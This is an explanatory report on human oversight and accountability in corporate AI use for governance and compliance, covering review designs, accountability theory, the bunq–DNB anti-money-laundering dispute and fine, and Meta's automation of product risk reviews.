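# Human oversight and accountability when firms use AI for governance and compliance

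## What AI does in governance and compliance, and what oversight is for

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies used to direct a company and keep its managers in check. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and supervises the executives, and auditors test what the executives report. Compliance is the narrower work of making sure that a firm follows the law and its own rules, and the staff and systems that do this work form the compliance function. Much of the work in both fields is reading documents, comparing facts with rules and recording the result, and firms are giving more of it to artificial intelligence (AI). They use it to screen customers for money laundering, detect fraud, review new products for legal risk, answer employees' questions about rules and prepare papers for boards.

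A firm that uses AI for governance and compliance saves time and money, but it may end up making decisions about customers and workers that nobody on its staff understands, can correct or is accountable for. The usual remedies are human review, an explanation and a way to appeal. People disagree about how much these remedies improve the decisions and how much they only make the decisions easier to accept.

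### One payment, four steps

Suppose a shopkeeper receives £9,000 from abroad, far more than she usually takes in a week. Her bank's monitoring software compares the payment with a set of rules and her past behaviour, then raises an alert, which is a case for further examination. A compliance analyst looks up the sender, compares names with sanctions lists and perhaps asks the shopkeeper for an invoice. If she has simply sold a large order, the alert was a false positive, meaning that it concerned innocent conduct. If doubts remain, the analyst passes the file to a manager, who decides whether to release the money, report the shopkeeper to the authorities or close her account. Months later, an auditor who had no part in the case checks a sample of files to see whether the analyst and the manager followed the procedure and wrote down their reasons. The board's legal duties include overseeing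 such systems.

AI can now be used at each step. In monitoring, models that learn patterns from past transactions supplement fixed thresholds. The time saved is easiest to see in the analyst's work. *AI Adoption in Risk and Compliance* (deRitis, 2025) reports that AI has cut the time for verifying documents and matching names from days to hours, and that large language models, which read and write text, now do much of the first reading and drafting. It also says that a person is still needed for cases involving prominent public officials, complicated ownership or an ambiguous match with a sanctions list. These limits deserve more weight than the reported gains, because deRitis is an economist at Moody's Analytics, whose parent company sells into this market. At the manager's step, software may recommend an outcome. If no person actually makes the decision, it is automated, even if a manager's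 name is on the file. Auditors can use software to read every file, where a person would have read a few dozen.

Of the financial firms that answered a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% were using or piloting AI for money-laundering and customer identity checks, and 57% for fraud detection. In Britain, 86% of financial firms use AI for some purpose, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), which draws on a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms' conduct. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022.

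Such totals count a bank that drafts emails with AI the same as one that uses it to freeze accounts. The 2026 survey's figures on autonomy are more useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. These numbers are rough, because only about 100 firms responded and they described themselves, but they suggest that people still formally hold most decisions.

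### Where the reviewer stands

In human review, a person examines an AI output and has the power to change it. Its effect depends heavily on when it takes place. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, describes a range of human roles. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, she approves actions that the system has prepared. At the far end, she only observes the system as it acts within preset limits.

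With review before a decision, the firm takes no action against the shopkeeper until a person agrees. This suits harms that are hard to undo, such as closing an account, but every case has to wait for a reviewer.

When review comes after a decision, the system acts first and a person checks the case later, either because it has some unusual feature or because the customer appeals. The firm can still act quickly, but the shopkeeper may already have missed her rent by the time someone checks. A reviewer who sees only appeals also learns nothing about the people who did not know how to complain or did not think it worth the trouble.

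In supervision by sampling, staff review a random selection of cases to estimate how often the system errs, so no person reads most cases. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Sampling can therefore reveal a fault that no reviewer would notice from single files, but it does not help a customer whose file is not in the sample. The sample must also include payments that the software let through, since alerts alone cannot reveal the crimes that the system missed.

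Mills expects firms to match their controls to the risk, automating more of the routine actions that they can easily reverse and applying stronger controls where much is at stake for the customer. This is sensible, but it assumes that human review improves decisions. In his report, he calls human oversight "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. Psychologists call it automation bias when such reliance leads people to follow a machine that is wrong. The reverse error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. If a reviewer never overrides the system, its recommendations may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped checking them.

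Lack of information is a practical problem too, because many firms buy their AI systems. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British respondents consider most important, 凤凰网 reports. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these products, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. An analyst at such a firm may have full authority to overrule the software but very little information for deciding when to do so.

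### Who answers, and to whom

The standard analysis of accountability requires more than the presence of a reviewer, which firms often treat as proof of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines and dismissal to career damage from bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only providing information.

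Bovens was writing about public officials, but his scheme fits the bank reasonably well. The analyst answers to the manager, and the bank answers to its regulator. The software cannot be the actor because, although it may generate an explanation, it cannot face consequences. The shopkeeper can ask questions and take her business elsewhere, but she is a forum in Bovens's sense only if the bank has to justify its conduct to her. In money-laundering cases, the law may forbid the bank even to tell her that it has reported her. Someone else, such as a court or an ombudsman, then has to ask on her behalf.

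Transparency and stakeholder consultation are common substitutes for accountability, but neither meets the definition. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, but it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, so a bank can publish a long description of its monitoring model and still answer to nobody. Consultation with stakeholders (customers, workers, investors, regulators and others with an interest in the firm's decisions) takes place before the firm acts, whereas accountability requires the firm to give an account afterwards.

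Regulators and firms also disagree about who should be responsible for AI. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution (38%). Only 18% of firms agreed, and 35% preferred to decide case by case. If a firm waits for a failure before deciding who is responsible, no one has a clear duty to prevent it.

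### Acceptance and entitlement

Accountability concerns what a firm owes to those who can judge it, while legitimacy, as organisational scholars use the word, concerns what people think of the firm. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, trace most current usage to sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition, "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of a society. Suchman later advised scholars to drop "desirable" because it blurs legitimacy with reputation. A customer may dislike her bank and still regard it as a proper institution whose decisions she should accept. Researchers can measure this belief, called perceived legitimacy, in surveys.

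People usually don't think about whether an organisation is legitimate. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations whose legitimacy people take for granted, those that people have examined and found proper, and those whose legitimacy is in debate. Most customers take their bank's legitimacy for granted until it freezes an account without giving a reason. Losing legitimacy harms an organisation because most stakeholders deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and organisations in dispute have less freedom and are monitored more closely.

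Whether people accept a firm's power is a separate question from whether the firm should have it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) make this argument against much of the writing on automated decisions in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. People can be wrong about a firm, as the public was when it thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron before their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap between what people accept and what is justified to be especially wide for automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software seems objective, and trade secrecy keeps outsiders from checking.

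Stone and Mittelstadt allow that an automated decision can have a legitimate basis. An insurer that sets premiums by software, for example, may be using a power that the law gave it long ago. They are concerned about new power, such as when a supplier makes choices that the institution used to make. A statute may entitle a bank to hold a shopkeeper's payment, but no comparable mandate covers the software company that decided how unusual a payment must be to count as suspicious. They consider consent a poor remedy because people often cannot understand such systems or avoid them. Evidence that customers are content therefore does not settle whether the power is justified. They accept that this evidence still matters to the firm, because a system that the public refuses to deal with will not last.

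### What review costs and what it buys

Review, explanation and appeal take up some of the time the firm wanted to save by using AI. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to examine an alert, and AI cuts this to ten by assembling the file and proposing an answer. The work on 1,000 alerts then falls from 500 hours to about 167. If the analyst repeats the full examination for one alert in five to check the proposal, that adds 100 hours. If she repeats it for all of them, the total rises to about 667 hours, more than without AI. The firm therefore saves time only as long as people examine fewer cases or examine them less closely.

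Yet a decision that nobody accepts also costs a firm money, because customers complain, leave or sue, employees work around the system, and regulators open inquiries. So a firm has two reasons to pay for review, which may catch errors and may make the outcome acceptable to those who lose by it. Part of the second effect may come from procedural fairness, which is fairness in how a firm reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. Review can bring one benefit without the other, since a reviewer who corrects nothing may still reassure customers, while customers may never notice a sampling programme that removes a serious fault. Firms are also poorly placed to calculate whether review is worth its cost, given that 55% of those in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found it difficult to measure the value of AI.

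For stable systems with narrow tasks, there is a strong case that automation and oversight conflict little. Two analysts may treat the same payment differently, and the same analyst may be stricter on Monday than on Friday. Software can apply one standard to everyone and record each step, which gives an auditor or a court more to work with than a hurried note. If it also produces fewer false positives, the bank saves labour and a shopkeeper whose payment would have been wrongly held gets her money sooner.

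It is weaker for language models. Mills lists consistency among AI's possible gains, but warns that models may give different answers to similar questions when the wording or settings change. He also warns that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. A full log of a model's output does not supply that reason. Even a good record serves only the first part of accountability, the duty to inform. Someone still has to read it and be able to act on it.

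### Procedures for show

An older argument gives reason to doubt that a review procedure does what its description promises. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as the mark of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. Conformity brings support and resources but tends to conflict with efficiency. Organisations often cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while daily work proceeds independently of it. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results disappear from view. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples, mainly from schools and hospitals, but did not measure how often decoupling happens. In their account, staff assume in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs and often make things work informally, so decoupling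 is not plain deceit.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, applies the idea to AI. He distinguishes a firm's visible committees, policies and audits from its actual ability to change or stop a system, and suggests that regulation may expand these structures while control shrinks. One example is an advisory committee with no veto. The paper has no data, so its stronger claim, that more rules can cause a loss of control, remains a conjecture.

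The weaker suspicion can be tested in each firm. The relevant facts are whether the reviewer can stop a decision, how many minutes she has for each case, what she sees besides the recommendation, how often she overrides it, and whether anyone checks if her overrides were right. A firm could collect most of this from its own systems. Meyer and Rowan also explain why it might prefer not to. When a firm's structure no longer matches its work, close inspection only documents the inefficiency.

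## Money-laundering checks at bunq: a ruling for AI and a fine over follow-up

Banks seldom let outsiders see how their staff handle alerts. A dispute between bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam, and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, has made an unusual amount of this work public. In October 2022 bunq won most of a court case about its use of AI to work out what customers want an account for. In May 2025 DNB fined the bank €2.6 million because its staff had not properly followed up warning signs in four customers' files.

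The ruling and the fine deal with different stages of the same process. The fine covers conduct between January 2021 and May 2022, before the ruling, so bunq did not win the right to use AI and then get fined for misusing it. The fine also concerns high-risk customers, whereas the main issue in court was how bunq treated ordinary ones.

### From profile to report

Dutch law requires a bank to keep checking whether a customer's transactions fit what it knows about her and the risk she poses, and to look into the source of her money where necessary. *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), in which the supervisor DNB rejected bunq's objection to the fine, divides transaction monitoring into three parts: a system that generates alerts, a process for assessing them, and reports to the government's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU).

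When a customer opens an account, the bank creates a profile of what it expects of her, such as the amount that will pass through the account each month, and puts her in a risk class. Software then compares her transactions with the profile and with fixed rules, such as one that flags payments involving certain companies. A machine-learning model may also score each transaction for how unusual it is, and a score above a threshold set by the bank produces an alert. bunq used both rules and a model, so a single payment could produce several alerts. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision imposing the fine, gives two of the alert labels, "Above machine learning model threshold" and "transaction high risk company".

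An analyst then examines the alert, with access to the customer's earlier alerts and investigations. If she finds a plausible explanation, she closes the alert. If not, the bank reports the transaction to the FIU as unusual, and investigators can follow it up. The lawyer Affourtit, in a note on a Rotterdam court ruling, explains that the bank must report without delay once the first handler or a compliance officer has judged that there is reason to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. In that account, the deadline runs from this person's judgement rather than from a high score.

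The bank should also update the customer's profile with what the analyst learns. If the customer no longer matches the profile, the bank may watch her more closely or end the relationship.

### The regular user profile

Banks traditionally fill in a customer's profile by asking the customer questions. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, a law firm's commentary on the court case, reports that bunq instead used data analysis and AI to construct a "regular user profile" with a low risk of money laundering, and assumed that the vast majority of its retail customers would behave accordingly. Another law firm's commentary, Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no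 more than €10,000. The bank kept checking whether each customer still fitted the profile. When one did not, it asked the customer questions and changed the customer's profile if necessary.

Under such limits, a nurse who receives her salary and pays her rent would never have to explain her transactions. If she sold her car and her balance rose to €14,000, the bank might ask where the money came from.

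A good argument for this method is that a criminal can lie on a form, and an honest customer may not know in advance how she will use the account. Bird & Bird therefore consider what a bank learns from monitoring to be usually much more accurate than what customers tell it beforehand. bunq (2022) made the same point in a letter to its users, describing the questionnaires of traditional banks as a way of asking people whether they were fraudsters. The method's weakness is that it works only if the bank notices when a customer departs from the expected profile and deals with it. A launderer who keeps to small sums may stay inside the profile, and questioning a customer is of little use if nobody reads the answer critically.

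The law requires a bank to establish the purpose and nature of a customer relationship before it begins, and DNB objected that bunq did so only afterwards, through monitoring. DNB wanted bunq to explicitly ask every new customer, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported. DNB also argued that if all retail customers start with the same profile, the bank cannot tell which transactions are unusual for a particular person. In July 2019 it formally instructed bunq to change its practice. bunq went to court, which Dutch banks rarely do against their supervisor, and the case eventually reached the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law.

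### What the tribunal decided

On 18 October 2022, the tribunal agreed with bunq on the main point (ECLI:NL:CBB:2022:707). The law requires a bank to be able to assess the risk of serving a customer but leaves the method open. A reasoned assumption about the purpose of the account can be enough. On this reading, bunq did establish that purpose at the start, and its later checks only tested whether the assumption still held. DNB's objection to the monitoring also failed, because it rested on the claim that bunq knew too little about its customers. The tribunal also allowed bunq to update business customers' files from information it already had, without questioning those customers again.

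bunq lost on other points. The tribunal upheld DNB's findings that the bank had not properly investigated the source of customers' money and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions and others close to them. Allen & Overy list only these two breaches. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third, over establishing who ultimately owns a customer. DNB's later summary of the ruling supports the longer list, since it includes the legal provision on ownership.

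bunq presented the result as a firm endorsement of its technology, which claims too much. The tribunal's reasoning, as the two law firms report it, turns on what the law demands and on what DNB had managed to substantiate. Nothing in it establishes that bunq's model catches more launderers than a questionnaire does. The part that bunq lost deserves as much attention. DNB cites the ruling for the principle that if a customer's payslip does not match the size of her transactions, the bank has to ask further questions. A model can point out the mismatch, but someone still has to ask, read the reply and decide whether to believe it. Much of what DNB later punished was a failure to do this.

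### Four customer files

For its 2022 investigation, DNB selected 26 customers whom bunq had classed as high-risk, 15 private customers and 11 businesses. It later added ten files of customers whom bunq had accepted after 1 April 2022, because the bank said its improvements would show in those files. DNB concluded that 24 of the 36 files fell short of the legal standard for monitoring, and it based the fine on four of them. These figures are not an error rate for the whole bank, because DNB was looking for risky and conspicuous customers.

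DNB also used machine learning to find private customers worth examining. It ran an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual records. bunq complained that this method risked bias, missing context and opacity. DNB answered that its supervisors had made the final selection themselves, much the same assurance that banks give about their own models.

The file on a flower trader is the most detailed. DNB reports that when the account opened, bunq expected €20,000 to €40,000 a month to pass through it. Within months the customer wrote that its monthly turnover was in the millions, much of it from Russia and Belarus. An analyst found that the customer's documents showed "full transparency" and proposed clearing the account, and a colleague confirmed this at the analyst's request. Neither seems to have noticed that nearly all the suppliers on the customer's new list were Dutch, although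 the customer had also named Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia as sources of its flowers.

The monitoring system flagged 66 payments from one company in Moscow, but DNB found no visible assessment for 57 of them, worth more than €3.5 million. Some of the notes that analysts did write are hard to reconcile with the payments. In two of them, analysts explained incoming money by saying that the customer uses the account for "regular business expenses". Another note describes the payments as not unusually large or rounded, though DNB thought the large round sums should have worried the bank.

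bunq's follow-up on a customer who traded in cryptocurrency was incomplete and inconsistent. The system produced 248 alerts, and bunq recorded an explanation for 54. Its own staff had written that the customer was "likely to be involved in money laundering" and had decided to ask for more information, but DNB found no sign of a thorough investigation afterwards. The bank reported 70 of his transactions to the FIU. DNB could not work out why it had chosen those, because analysts had treated very similar payments differently, such as by reporting the rent for one period but not for another. bunq also reported one transaction even though a note on the alert said the risk signs did not yet justify further action.

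The third file concerns a dealer in second-hand luxury watches whose annual turnover had grown by 1,200% within three years. An analyst noticed that turnover had passed the expected level, but nobody asked the customer about it.

In the remaining file, the software failed first by producing no alerts. The customer was a minor who had received money through more than 300 payment requests, often in amounts that were high for her age, and had withdrawn €8,180 in cash. Another bank eventually warned bunq of possible dating fraud. The bank held the money and questioned her. Her explanations changed, and bunq released the money after looking at screenshots of a chat. DNB found gaps in those screenshots. It also criticised bunq for looking only at the payments in the warning and not at the whole account, where DNB saw a pattern that can indicate human trafficking, drug dealing or fraud.

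### Who must act on an alert

bunq's objection ran to about 130 pages, after an earlier response of three. Its most important factual claim was that analysts had assessed every alert. They often did so in batches of similar transactions, the bank explained, so the lack of a note on one alert did not mean that nobody had looked at it. They also chose their reasons for closing alerts from a fixed list, to keep the records uniform.

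Batches are a sensible way to handle repetitive alerts, and a missing note is weak evidence of a missing review. But DNB pointed out that bunq first mentioned batches in June 2025, three years after the investigation began. The lists bunq then supplied had no dates, their alert numbers did not match those in earlier records, and in some batches no alert had an explanation. DNB held that a bank bears the risk of its own poor records. The fixed list may also help explain the odd notes about business expenses, since choosing a stock phrase takes less thought than writing a reason.

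bunq also argued that DNB was asking too much. Its analysts deal with thousands of files, and a bank is a gatekeeper, not a detective agency. It quoted a letter of May 2025 in which the finance minister wrote that the fight against money laundering had gone too far in practice. DNB replied that it had examined only high-risk customers, for whom the law expects more effort, and that what counted was the quality of the checks. The numbers of alerts, reviews and reports that bunq had listed did not establish that.

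In 2022 bunq won because the law prescribes a result and leaves the method to the bank. DNB accepted this reading in 2025, but held that a bank free to choose its method is responsible for the result. Permission to use machines for detection therefore does not settle who must act on what they detect. The fine only partly answers that question, because it falls on the bank, and the public version of the decision omits the names of the directors and of the person who agreed to clear the flower trader's account. Whether anyone inside bunq had to account for these closures has not been made public.

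DNB rejected the objection on 14 October 2025. bunq appealed to the court on 24 November, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). The fine was therefore not final when DNB last updated that notice in December 2025. DNB counted the bank's completed repair programme in its favour. A bunq spokesperson told the technology news site Silicon Canals that the bank uses the most advanced technology and keeps strengthening its systems. That is a reasonable reply about the file without alerts, but it does not address the files in which the technology raised hundreds of alerts and people did little with them.

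### What an alert costs

In its objection, bunq also said that no monitoring system is watertight, and that a bank can miss fewer cases only by accepting more false positives. An example with invented figures shows how much work this trade-off involves.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are suspicious. Its model catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. That produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 7.4% of the 10,790 alerts are correct. Even with a 1% error rate, false alerts outnumber correct ones because there are 999 innocent transactions for every suspicious one. At 20 minutes per alert, analysts need about 3,600 hours to review them all.

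If a better model halved the rate of false positives and still caught 80%, the total would fall to 5,795 alerts and the work to about 1,930 hours. The table compares this improvement with two cheaper ways to save time.

| Illustrative case | Alerts | Share correct | Hours | Suspicious transactions not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,790 | 7.4% | about 3,600 | 200 |
| Better model halves false positives | 5,795 | 13.8% | about 1,930 | 200 |
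| Higher threshold halves false positives, but the model catches only 70% | 5,695 | 12.3% | about 1,900 | 300 |
| Original model, five minutes per alert, analysts wrongly close a quarter of the correct ones | 10,790 | 7.4% | about 900 | 400 |

The first three rows assume that analysts never make a mistake. Even then, the better model leaves 200 suspicious transactions undetected, because they produce no alert for an analyst to review. The bank could use the time it has saved, about 1,665 hours, to check 4,995 of the transactions that the model let through, at 20 minutes each. If it chose them at random, it could expect to find about one of the 200. DNB's suggestion is more promising. An analyst who looks at the customer's whole account when handling an alert may notice similar payments that the system missed, and the bank can use them to improve the system. However, this uses up some of the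 saved time because each alert takes longer, and it would not have helped with the minor, whose account produced no alerts.

The last row is the most worrying because it takes the fewest hours. A manager who looked only at hours would prefer hurried reviews to a better model, and it would be some time before the results showed that reviews were hurried. At the starting point, an analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right in more than 92% of cases. This failure differs from automation bias because the system flags cases for attention, and the reviewer has learned from experience that checking them is usually wasted effort. The reviewer error rate of a quarter in the table is only an assumption, and the actual rate would have to be measured.

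DNB's counts from 2025 are evidence that alerts can go unattended. Of the 248 alerts about the cryptocurrency trader, 194 (78%) had no visible assessment. The share was 86% for the Moscow company's payments to the flower trader and 76% (16 of 21) for another Russian payer. DNB chose these files because they stood out, and the reviews may have been better than the records show. The figures also don't measure how much work the AI saved. bunq told DNB that combining rules with machine learning had made its monitoring more effective, but the public version of the decision omits the share of customers whose transactions led to an alert. Shorter processing times, such as those deRitis reports, can't substitute for that figure, because hurried closures also shorten them.

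Some evidence suggests that follow-up can improve. By bunq's count, only two of the ten files of customers it had accepted after 1 April 2022 fell short of the standard, which would mean that 22 of the 26 earlier files did. The bank had by then changed its procedures for investigating customers and recording the results, which suggests that these procedures matter as well as the model. The comparison is rough, because bunq had picked four of the ten later files itself and the new accounts had existed for only a few months, which left less time for things to go wrong.

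### What the bank may tell the customer

Closer follow-up means more questions for customers, many of whom will be innocent. The bank cannot always tell them why it is asking. Dutch law, like that of other EU countries, forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them to the FIU, because someone who learns of a report can move the money, destroy documents or warn others before investigators act. Banks also keep the settings of their monitoring systems secret, because a criminal who knew that a model flags balances above €10,000 could keep €9,000 in each of several accounts.

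The bank can still tell the customer that it is holding a payment, ask what the payment was for and list the documents it needs. It cannot say that it has filed a report, or give an explanation from which she could work this out. This limit is hard to apply in practice, because questions also reveal suspicion. bunq told the minor that it did not believe her first explanation and that dating fraud might be involved. A business that receives its third request for invoices in a month can guess that the bank is suspicious. Cautious staff may therefore use standard phrases, which do little to help an innocent customer clear up a mistake.

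This limits what human review can do for the customer. Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions about customers, but the reviewer, like the software, cannot reveal a report. A more careful reviewer may make a better decision but still send the customer the same uninformative letter.

If bunq closes an account, the customer can complain to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. In January 2025, Kifid ordered bunq to reopen a payment account that it had blocked and then closed, because the bank had not sufficiently substantiated its right to end the relationship (Kifid, 2025). In March 2026, it ruled that bunq did not have to restore an account it had closed over investments in cryptocurrency and signs of improper use (Kifid, 2026). These binding decisions illustrate a workable compromise, in which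 the bank has to defend the closure on grounds it can disclose to an outside body, while any report to the FIU stays secret. Complaints also need an answer from the bank. In June 2026, the Dutch conduct regulator fined bunq €170,000 for not replying in time to customers who had fallen victim to online fraud (AFM, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2026).

No such route exists for the report itself, since a customer cannot contest a report she does not know about. bunq could not lawfully have told the man whose rent it had reported that it had done so. The supervisor can examine reports on customers' behalf, but its main concern is crime that the bank has missed. A bank that expects fines for reporting too little, and few complaints about reporting too much, has a reason to report when in doubt. DNB did criticise bunq for reporting the cryptocurrency trader's transactions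 arbitrarily, but only because arbitrary reports were a sign of poor monitoring.

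## Meta's automated review of product risks

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews whether new features are safe to launch, and its decisions can affect billions of people. Those people do not know that a review took place and cannot appeal, so their protection depends on how well Meta does it. Until 2025, human reviewers carried out almost all of these reviews. Software now makes the first assessment in most cases, and Meta has published no figures on how often those assessments are wrong.

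### The review before 2025

In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of telling users that they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), the agency later accused Facebook of breaking the settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms.

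The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to carry out a privacy review before it launches any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information and the safeguards against them, and Meta must record whether it ended in approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the risk is "material", Meta must also write a report that names the safeguards it decided against and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include products for minors and products that involve health, financial or biometric data.

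This provision does not explicitly require a person to make the assessment, and the order requires Meta to take account of more efficient technology when it updates its privacy programme. Automation is therefore not an obvious breach. But according to the law firm Kelley Drye, the review mainly affects pace. Meta may still launch risky features, but the requirement "slows down and opens the process to a deliberative review". An instant decision can produce the required record without that deliberation.

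An older version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes how the company used to review projects for privacy risks. Privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive. A technical check then confirmed that the engineers had built the agreed safeguards. Other reviews covered harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content.

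Meta reviewed about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month at that time. Meta (2025) put the figure at 1,400, and a newer version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* puts it at 1,800, 50% more than the first figure. Much of the work was repetitive, so the growth in volume is a good reason to automate at least part of it.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about Meta's product reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reports that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People review a project only in some cases, such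 as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, and NPR reports that the product team decides whether to involve them. Decisions about products and data in the European Union stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people still handled "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be true, since even a feature for teenagers involves minor decisions, such as how long to keep an error log. Meta does not appear to have published its definition of low risk, so outsiders cannot check whether the automated decisions meet it.

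Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*Meta's risk evolution*, 2025). "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. Youth protection was among the areas where the process would start.

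Sherman's description is reassuring in one respect, because fixed rules are easier to test than a chatbot that answers compliance questions in its own words. But if software applies a rule to a feature and nobody looks at the feature before launch, the decision about that feature is still automated, even though people set the policy.

### Objections from former staff and EPIC

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He still saw room for some automation, as did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, though she wanted people to keep a check on the system. An unnamed former employee thought the change was almost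 "self-defeating", because outsiders examine every Meta launch and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. All of them spoke before the new process had a track record. Krieger's point about incentives is the most useful because it concerns the design of the process and does not depend on early results.

The privacy group EPIC objected to any use of AI for this work. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that AI repeats patterns from its training, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products again and overlook new dangers. They add that a proper review considers who will use a product and in what social setting. They also fear that Meta's leaders will use the system to avoid responsibility for their own policies.

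Their claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong, since a language model can raise a danger that no earlier reviewer wrote down. The argument about past approvals is better, and it also applies to human-written rules if the people who write them adopt the company's earlier tolerance for risk. But one of EPIC's own examples weakens the case for returning to the old system. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

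### Meta's account of March 2026

Meta's fullest description of the process is *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information before a review could start. He says AI now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. He wants a culture in which manual processes "are the fallback — not the default". The table shows his account alongside the earlier documents.

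| Point | NPR's documents, 2025 | Protti, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the project | The product team fills in a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents and scans proposals |
| First assessment | "Instant decision" in most cases | AI makes a first pass in most cases |
| Check on the result | The product team verifies that it has met the requirements | Experts are "double checking for accuracy" |
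| Cases for people | New risks, or when the product team asks | "Novel and high-impact" cases |
| Share automated | Up to 90% | No figure |
| After launch | No details, though Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions | Continued monitoring of safeguards |

The two accounts largely agree. Protti's remark about the fallback confirms one of NPR's more disputed findings, that human review is no longer the default. The main difference is the experts' double check. Protti does not specify whether experts check every assessment before launch or only a sample afterwards. If they check every one, Meta has kept much of what its critics feared it would lose, whereas a sample check is probably the audit that Meta mentioned in 2025.

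Meta could afford to check every case. At 1,800 cases a month and one hour each, the work would occupy about 11 full-time employees. Delay is a more likely obstacle, because product teams would have to wait for an expert instead of getting an instant decision.

### Job cuts and a dispute over the order

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Those affected included programme managers for product risk, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 job cuts, but Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, describes the number as unspecified. In a memo first obtained by Business Insider and quoted by Radical Compliance, Protti told staff that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did".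 He credited a more consistent and automated process, which he said had also made results more accurate.

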